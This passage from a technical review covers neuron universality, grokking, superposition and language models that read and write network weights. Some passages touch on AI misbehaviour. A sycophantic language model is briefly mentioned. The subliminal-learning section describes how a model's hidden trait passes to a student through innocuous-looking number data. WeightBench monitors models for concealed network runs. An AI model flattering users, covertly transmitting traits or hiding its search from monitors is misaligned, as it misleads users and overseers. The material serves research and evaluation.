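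The researchers recorded each unit's activations on the same images. For each unit in the first network, they found the most correlated unit in the same layer of the second. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

When a unit has no partner, the other network may still represent the same information across several units. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, so the units don't match one to one. To test for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. They needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The two networks therefore seemed to cover similar small subspaces with different axes.

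Li and colleagues interpret this as a mix of a local code, in which single units reappear, and a slightly distributed one, in which small groups do. In a fully distributed code, each prediction would need a large share of the layer's units. Their evidence covers only the first two layers, because predictions in deeper layers were poor even with every unit available.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

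Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made the same comparison for language models, using five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, roughly as a rotation would, and subtracted the best correlation found there:

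excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match after mixing

The best match and the baseline are both averages over the other four models. A neuron with a best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.55, which is above the researchers' cutoff of 0.5, so it counts as universal. If the neurons' axes were no more special than any others, the excess would be about zero.

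In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. Most universal neurons responded to something clear, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. They were also active on fewer tokens than other neurons in the same layer.

The few neurons that recur across networks seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these "universal" neurons appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

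A neuron can have a clear meaning without having a counterpart in another network. A neuron for all cars, for instance, may have no close match in a network with separate neurons for different kinds of car. The share of 1% to 4% therefore need not conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in a recent model have one main function. The 0.5 cutoff is also arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

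Networks trained from different random seeds look more alike when the comparison doesn't rely on single units. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the internal structure of a small language model develops during training, using four seeds. The large-scale shape of the maps was very similar in all four. The main difference was in how a group of spacing tokens separated from the rest, which was similar for two seeds but not for the other two.

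### Addition on a clock face

The most detailed comparisons come from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2). The task is small enough that researchers can work out a trained network's whole mechanism and then check whether a network trained from another random seed learns the same one.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and began to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

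The network had learned to place numbers on circles. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for *a* and *b* into the sine and cosine for *a* + *b*. The output layer then gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over the frequencies the network uses. Every cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer.

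One frequency would be enough, but only by a small margin, since the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

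Nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. The inputs are one-hot, so the network receives no information about which numbers are neighbours. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same factor can turn any frequency into any other while keeping all the sums correct. There are 56 frequencies and about 3.8 million possible sets of five, so the starting weights and the random selection of training pairs must determine which set the network learns.

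In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to related tasks, such as working out the single rearrangement of five objects that is equivalent to doing two rearrangements in a row. A network can do this by representing each of the 120 possible rearrangements as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. There are six basic, non-trivial ways to represent them, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. The simplest, called the sign, is a single number that is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

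Chughtai and colleagues analysed networks across seven groups of operations, two architectures and four seeds each. All the networks used this general method, but they differed in which matrices they used and how many. Across 50 seeds of the five-object task, most networks learned two kinds of matrix, usually the sign and a set of four-by-four matrices. Some learned more, and none learned the largest kind. The researchers conclude that universality holds in a "weak" form, in which networks share principles, but not in a "strong" form, in which they share specific features and circuits.

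The choice was random, but some options were much more likely than others. The sign consistently came first, as one would expect of an easy pattern. However, two kinds of four-by-four matrices that seemed equally complex appeared at quite different rates. The more common kind even performs worse for a given total size of weights. Researchers cannot yet predict these odds.

### One algorithm or two?

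*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks learn two different algorithms for modular addition. In the "clock", the network adds the two angles, as above. In the "pizza", it adds the two points on the circle as vectors. The sum points halfway between them, and its length is

2|cos(θ/2)|

where θ is the angle between the points. If the two points are opposite each other, the sum is zero and that frequency gives no answer, so the network has to rely on others. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

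Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took the earlier researchers' published clock and pizza networks and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the disc that results from adding two points on a circle, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. They argue that the clock does not arise naturally. They found a torus instead in a network that received the vectors for the two numbers side by side rather than added together.

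*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this. The earlier study measured how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, and reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The 2026 networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 with every seed, so by this measure they are clearly clocks. A torus network might score as high, since the neurons in the one Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied were about equally active whatever the distance. The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how finely one distinguishes them. Circles are less controversial, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them in networks trained on this task.

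### Same answers, different scores

Networks that use different frequencies can still give the same answers. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that all its modular-addition networks reached 100% accuracy, with final losses within 5% of each other. On a second task, based on a simple model of a magnet, final losses could differ by more than 50% between seeds, and one seed repeatedly failed to grok.

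The scores for the wrong answers are much less consistent. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the output scores of networks that differed only in their starting weights had a correlation of 0.446. If each network's scores were an equally weighted sum of cosines, the correlation would be 1 for two networks with the same frequencies and 0 for two with none in common. A correlation of 0.446 would fit networks that share some of their frequencies.

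Even a fixed random seed doesn't always determine the outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights many times. Tiny rounding differences, caused by adding numbers in a different order or running the program on a different device, changed whether the network trained from a given seed learned to generalise. The average success rate showed no detectable change. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a training method usually turns out.

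### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning in language models suggests that chance details of a model's starting point can matter in practice. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for wolves, generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on those data can still pick it up. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and found that it depends on teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched models. A teacher built on one company's model did not pass its trait to a student built on another's.

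A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose its output for numbers is w₁ + w₂ and its output for the trait is w₁. The teacher acquires the trait by raising w₁ by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the number output. Gradient descent raises both weights by ½, so the student's trait output rises by ½. In a network that happened to use w₁ with the opposite sign for the trait, the same training would lower the trait output by ½. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally, for a single small training step, that if teacher and student start from the same weights, matching the teacher's outputs on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher.

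Language models that share a starting point are usually fine-tuned from the same finished model rather than trained from the same random weights. But the relation between a model's number outputs and its preference for wolves is still accidental in the same sense, because nobody specified it and another model may not have it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) shows that the effect is fragile. LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. In the experiments, a teacher model told to love a certain animal continued lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed every reply that contained anything else, and a student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

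Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32, the figure was 50.4% when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but 19.9% when the instructions introduced the model as ChatGPT. The effect was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when training could change all the weights. It never appeared for some animals, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1 at all.

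These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but they don't fully explain it. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning also depends on a shared starting point, as one would expect if networks with similar abilities connect their outputs internally in different ways.

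### Do large models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that chance matters less as models improve. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world behind those data. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. As evidence, they report that better language models represent distances between things more like vision models do.

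This kind of convergence is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that only a small share of neurons are universal, because common similarity measures don't match individual neurons across networks. They calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the results between networks. Reordering or rotating a layer doesn't affect measures based on dot products.

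Superposition does affect them, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show mathematically. Suppose two networks represent exactly the same *n* features in *m* dimensions, with independent random directions. The overlaps between the directions distort the dot products differently in each network. For directions drawn from a normal distribution, two standard measures give a similarity of about

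m/(m + n + 1)

With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, this is only 0.09 out of 1, even though both networks represent the same features and a sparse decoder could recover them from either.

The distortion can reverse a similarity ranking. If two networks each have 1,000 features in 500 dimensions but share only half of them, the same calculation gives about 0.17, so they would look more alike than the two networks with identical features in 100 dimensions.

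Small models may share features even when their similarity scores are low, which makes the convergence hypothesis more plausible. But if larger models compress their features less, scores will rise with size even when the features stay the same, so a rising score is weaker evidence that models are becoming more alike. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 critique by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who questioned whether the trend is robust for measures of overall similarity but found better agreement on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

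The formula assumes that the two networks' directions are unrelated. Prieto and colleagues' circle of months suggests that training on similar data can produce similar overlaps, in which case the distortion would be smaller.

Liu and colleagues also tested real vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, sparse autoencoder latents from one model predicted the other's activations better than the raw activations did. They interpret this as a sign of hidden agreement between the models. However, they had trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, which gave the latents an advantage. Autoencoders trained separately often learn different latents even from the same model.

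### What comes back with a new seed

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several levels at which networks can resemble each other, from behaviour down to individual components. The evidence above suggests that chance affects individual units more than it affects the other levels.

| Level | Does it recur? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Seldom in language models, more often in the early layers of image classifiers | About 1% to 4% of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' models; 83% of first-layer units but 8% of fourth-layer units in Li and colleagues' classifiers |
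| Direction | Partly | Small groups of units cover similar subspaces along different axes (the first two layers of Li and colleagues' classifiers); the choice of matrices varies (Chughtai and colleagues) |
| Geometry | Often, apart from its orientation | Circles in seven studies of modular addition (*Beyond Neural Collapse*); similar large-scale maps for four seeds (*Embryology of a Language Model*) |
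| Algorithm | Mostly, if described in general terms | The same method for every group of operations that Chughtai and colleagues tested; disagreement over whether the clock and the pizza differ (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| Behaviour | Usually, on the task the network learned | 100% accuracy for every modular-addition seed, but a failed seed on another task (*Grokking vs. Learning*) |

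## Networks whose weights are written rather than learned

If a person or program set every weight in a network, its representational code can be compared with a learned one. This helps show which properties of learned codes come from training and which come from the task or from limited capacity.

### A program compiled into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on each token separately into MLP layers and operations that average over other positions into attention.

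One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has two steps:

1. is_x is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. frac_prevs is the average of is_x over all positions up to and including this one.

Tracr works out which values each variable can take, translates each step into an MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers. It then reserves separate coordinates of the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices. Here the stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. For the text "x a c x", the last two take these values:

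| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, written by the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, written by the attention layer | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The MLP layer is a lookup table that maps each token to 1 or 0. The attention layer gives equal weight to every position so far and writes the average of is_x into the last coordinate.

No two variables share a coordinate, so they don't interfere, but the stream has to be wide. Lindner and colleagues also made narrower versions by adding one matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the stream and expands what it reads. They trained only that matrix, using gradient descent. The compressed networks dropped features that the program didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition, much like the toy autoencoder. Although people wrote the algorithm, the directions were learned, and they overlapped when there were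 too few dimensions to keep them separate.

Researchers know the right explanation of a compiled network in advance, so they can use the network to test interpretability methods. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers were equivalent to the original programs. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this partly to the simple form of compiled weights, which ordinary training doesn't produce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that translates compiled transformers into ones with more typical weights.

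### A designed code that overlaps

Designers can also use superposition on purpose. Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name, both one-hot, and must decide whether both belong to the same athlete, out of eight famous ones. A hand-built solution uses six hidden neurons and gives each athlete a different set of three. Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan has 4, 5 and 6.

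Each neuron receives a weight of 1 from the first and last names of its four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it turns on only if both input names are on its list. The output adds up the six neurons and subtracts 2.5. "Babe Ruth" turns on three neurons and scores 0.5, which counts as famous. "Peyton Ruth" turns on only neurons 1 and 3 and scores −0.5. No two athletes have more than two neurons in common, so every false pair scores below zero. The number of neurons grows as 2 log₂ *n* for *n* athletes, so 64 athletes need 12.

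When the designers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, a couple of its neurons worked this way. Others formed pairs that used a method the designers hadn't expected. Each first name gets a number and the matching last name gets its negative, for example 1 for Babe, −1 for Ruth, 2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A famous person's full name adds up to 0, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron of the pair turns on if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, and either one pushes the output towards "not famous".

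Two such neurons are enough for any number of athletes, provided that no two share a name and the weights are precise enough to distinguish the numbers. But every famous pair produces the same activations, so a later layer can't recover the athlete's identity. The designed code preserves the identity, although the task doesn't require it. Someone who searched the trained network only for the code they would have designed would have missed half of what the network does.

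### Writing facts into an MLP layer

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated the weights of MLP layers that store large sets of facts. A fact links a key vector **k** (for France, say) to a value vector **v** (for Paris). A layer *g* stores the fact if its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any wrong one:

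g(k) · v(right) > g(k) · v(wrong)

The output therefore doesn't have to equal the value vector, and sometimes it shouldn't. Suppose the values lie on a line, with the right answer at 1 and a wrong one at 2. An output of 1 gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the wrong answer scores higher. An output of −1 gives them scores of −1 and −2, so the right answer scores higher.

Because only the ranking matters, the layer can store a compressed version of each value. An encoder maps each key to a short list of numbers, and a linear decoder expands that list into a full vector close enough to pick out the right answer. This construction takes 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one, and its weight count grows with the number of facts at the same rate as in layers trained by gradient descent. So efficient superposed storage doesn't require training, though the matching growth rates don't show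 that trained layers use the same mechanism.

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can use such a layer. In a one-layer transformer, they replaced the whole fact-storing MLP with another that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored about twice as high as ROME and other methods that adjust existing weights. The method works because the designers kept the facts in one replaceable part, which ordinary training doesn't do. The more facts they stored in a layer, the harder the layer was for the transformer to use.

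### Language models that write weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model can do the designer's job, using a method they called weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines this as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, following a description in ordinary language rather than using gradient descent.

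*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra examined the weights of small networks and named the game one network played, the shape another drew and the language a tiny transformer had learned. It couldn't tell which of two language models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could when it also inspected their attention patterns. It repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of the weights. It also wrote networks starting from all-zero weights, including several that play simple video games and one with about 1.5 million weights that plays Go.

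The most widely reported result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to IT之家's news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, the model had tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two MLP layers wrote to the residual stream, and weakened that direction. The share of answers cut off at the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

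Before the edit, only about 7% of the answers finished, so the score could hardly have been much higher. The edit let the model use an ability it already had. A control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, supports this reading, since Astra could raise that model's score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

### Understanding, search or memory

For the Qwen repair, Astra had a Python environment and up to 50 rounds in which to run the model, so trial and error may have helped. It wrote the game players in a single reply without tools, so it could not have tested them, but it might have remembered a published network.

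Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested that possibility with Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, close to the 517 that Takehi's team had reported. The researchers then asked for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one mirrored and one upside down. These scored 515 on average, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra had evidently worked from the rules. (A network trained by reinforcement learning scored only 25 in the original report, but the replication team considers that baseline weak.)

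The rules of Breakout also fit into a short program. There is no such program for recognizing handwritten digits, and Astra's networks for that task were right only 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time, and training the same network raises accuracy to 97%. Earlier models had also written good game strategies in Python about one generation before they could express them as weights. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new skill is translating a program into weights, which makes Astra something like an informal version of Tracr.

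Reading weights has similar limits. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game for all 12 networks they were shown, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the first layer of such a network has a weight for every square of the board, so a person can see where the objects are in a simple heatmap. On new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. For example, it recognised Whac-A-Mole but didn't work out that the agent hits a mole by doing nothing.

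Ahmed found a clearer case of guessing from memory when Opus 5.5 examined image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a well-known set of photographs with ten classes in a standard order, four of them vehicles and six animals. Opus correctly found that the output weights fall into these two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Opus still found the groups at their new positions, but every class name it gave was wrong because it named the classes in the standard order.

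The error reflects how the network's output code arose. Training determined which classes have similar weights, and Opus could read those similarities. But the dataset's creators decided that the first output stands for "airplane", and that convention is in a list outside the network. Without that list, one must infer each class from the visual features that lead to its output, and Opus showed no sign of tracing those features through the middle layers.

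According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thinks it likely that Astra can do all this only because it learned from earlier human experiments. If he is right, Astra's edits are no less effective, but it is less likely to succeed on an unfamiliar kind of network.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tried to separate understanding from search by limiting how often a language model may run the network it is working on. A program monitors the model's arithmetic for hidden runs of the network and attempts at gradient descent. Flagged work scores 0 until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any by publication, so the scores are lower bounds.

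The score for each of the 42 tasks is

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

where *G* is the gain as a share of the possible gain, *D* the loss of other abilities, *u* the size of the edit and *c* the share of the computing budget used. An edit that achieves half the possible gain but costs 10 percentage points elsewhere scores at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
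|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks from zeros | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks. On the 38 tasks both models attempted, Sol averaged 0.57 and Opus 0.55. Both did well at reading small networks and writing new ones, even without running them. No model came close to matching a fix found by gradient descent in repairing a language model, and the Claude models did no better than chance at distinguishing impossible edits from difficult ones. It seems much easier for these models to design a new code than to work with one that training produced.

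### What a written network looks like

Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The network ignores the bricks. Astra and Opus each translated the network back into a Python program using only the weights and the rules of the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

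In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) looked for the same signs in hundreds of networks that language models had written for 20 unpublished games. He also rebuilt 21 language-task networks from *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026).

| Written networks | Weights that are exactly zero | Others that are small integers or powers of two |
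|---|---|---|
| Game players with a prescribed architecture | 97% | 86% |
| Game players with an architecture the writer chose | 93% | 90% |
| Networks for language tasks | 99% | 95% |

Training the prescribed architecture on the same games produced a very different code. In the first layer of a trained network, every channel responded to all 16 colours, with a different pattern of weights for each. In the written networks, 73% of the channels that read colour treated many colours alike. The trained networks failed when the game changed its colours and drawing style, even on levels they had practised. On those levels, the success rate of one type fell from 92% to 13%. The same change lowered the success rate of the written networks by at most eight percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the writers had read the game's source code, while the trained networks had seen only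 a few levels.

But written networks are extremely fragile. Lehmann trained 18 written players further with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. By the first checkpoint, their success on new levels had fallen from 51% to 4%, although their weights had changed by only about one part in 10,000. A random change of the same size did nearly as much damage, so the direction of the training update wasn't especially harmful. Even noise a thousand times smaller reduced success to 31%, mostly by making zero weights slightly non-zero.

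One likely reason is that the prescribed architecture repeats one step 128 times. If the signal leaking through a weight that was originally zero grows by 10% per repetition, it ends up about 200,000 times as large. The learned solution for the athletes' names withstood noise of nearly 10% of each weight, but that network is far smaller and does not repeat a step in this way.

When Lehmann asked three models for weights that tolerate noise, two wrote networks that withstood about 10,000 times as much noise as before. Further training still ruined these networks, because the first update was now 10 to 100 times larger. He concludes that the models write programs in the form of networks, but notes that his instructions favoured such designs by ruling out fitting and search.

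### One fact per row

Given a free choice of structure, language models tend to avoid superposed storage. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three of them to write a model that answers multiple-choice science questions. All three chose a table with one fact per row. In Opus's version, each of the 4,288 rows lists about seven of 3,368 concepts. Leaving out some refinements, the score of an answer is

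score = max over facts of (k · q)(k · o)

where *k* is the row for a fact, *q* represents the question and *o* the answer. For the question of what helps a bird fly, "hollow bones" scores 70 thanks to a row saying that hollow bones make birds light. The other answers score at most 22. Taking the maximum removes the interference that a linear associator would have suffered.

Deleting one row changed about one of the 3,530 test answers, so the writer could find and correct a mistake without disturbing anything else. When Opus wrote the same facts into a transformer, the result did worse than a keyword search through the original sentences. The code is local for facts but distributed for concepts, since a concept such as "bird" appears in many rows.

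The best table answered 54.4% of the questions correctly. Small networks trained from scratch on 3,358 questions reached at most 32.7%, but a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B fine-tuned on those questions reached 82.1% because it had already been trained on large amounts of text. Storing one fact per row helps a writer who has to check every entry, but training by gradient descent doesn't require that check.

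### Copying an edit and repeating its method

Training with a new random seed changes which units perform which function, so an edit designed for one network shouldn't work in another. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *WeightCode*. They got around this by having Opus 5.5 write programs that examine a network, select which weights to change, and change them.

The exclusive-or network shows why this helps. Suppose the weight from its second hidden unit to the output is −1 instead of −2. Adding −1 to that weight repairs the network. In a copy with the hidden units swapped, the same edit reduces the other unit's output weight from 1 to 0, and the network outputs 0 for every input. A program that finds the unit active only when both inputs are on, and sets its output weight to −2, repairs both networks.

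Ten such programs made an image classifier more robust to problems such as visual noise. The researchers ran the same programs on five classifiers with the same architecture but different seeds. On average, the programs kept between 83% and 110% of their original gains, whereas copying the changed weights gave almost none. One program measures how noise shifts the activations, finds MLP units that are nearly idle on clean images, and turns some of them into units that subtract the shift. It can do this wherever the idle units are. The classifiers must therefore share enough structure for the same search to succeed in each, even though their units don't correspond.

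Another program extended a learned code. A transformer had learned to carry out commands such as "walk twice", but its training data included "jump" only by itself, and it got every combination with "jump" wrong. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and gave "jump" its own output. Changing just 257 weights raised accuracy on the new combinations to 99.8%. This is the automatic generalisation that Hinton and colleagues expected of distributed codes.

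### Training towards a more local code

Developers can also take an approach between writing weights and ordinary training, in which gradient descent finds the weights but is restricted in the kind of code it produces. Ropinski and Kranz (2026) describe one such method in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*. At each training step, their program makes a simple temporary edit that should move one concept, such as a species of bird, to another class. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar edits would work better and have fewer side effects. This is meant to place each concept in a few distinctive units or along one clean direction.

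On a task where the classifier confused two classes, the method raised Astra's repair score from 0.46 to 0.79. In four of nine settings, ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit and the method added little. These scores show that the networks became easier to edit, but they are only indirect evidence that the code became more local.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a stricter limit in 2025, when they trained small transformers with most of the weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers with the same loss, and many of their neurons stood for recognisable concepts. But these transformers needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Holding more weights at zero made the models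 easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which part of a network learns something. During training, it blocks some gradients so that chosen examples change only certain weights. In one experiment, a network learned to represent the digits 0 to 4 in one half of a layer and 5 to 9 in the other. With language models, the researchers used the method to confine a topic to some of the units and then removed those units, which made the models somewhat worse on other text. The code inside such units can still be distributed, as with the modules in the July 2026 study.
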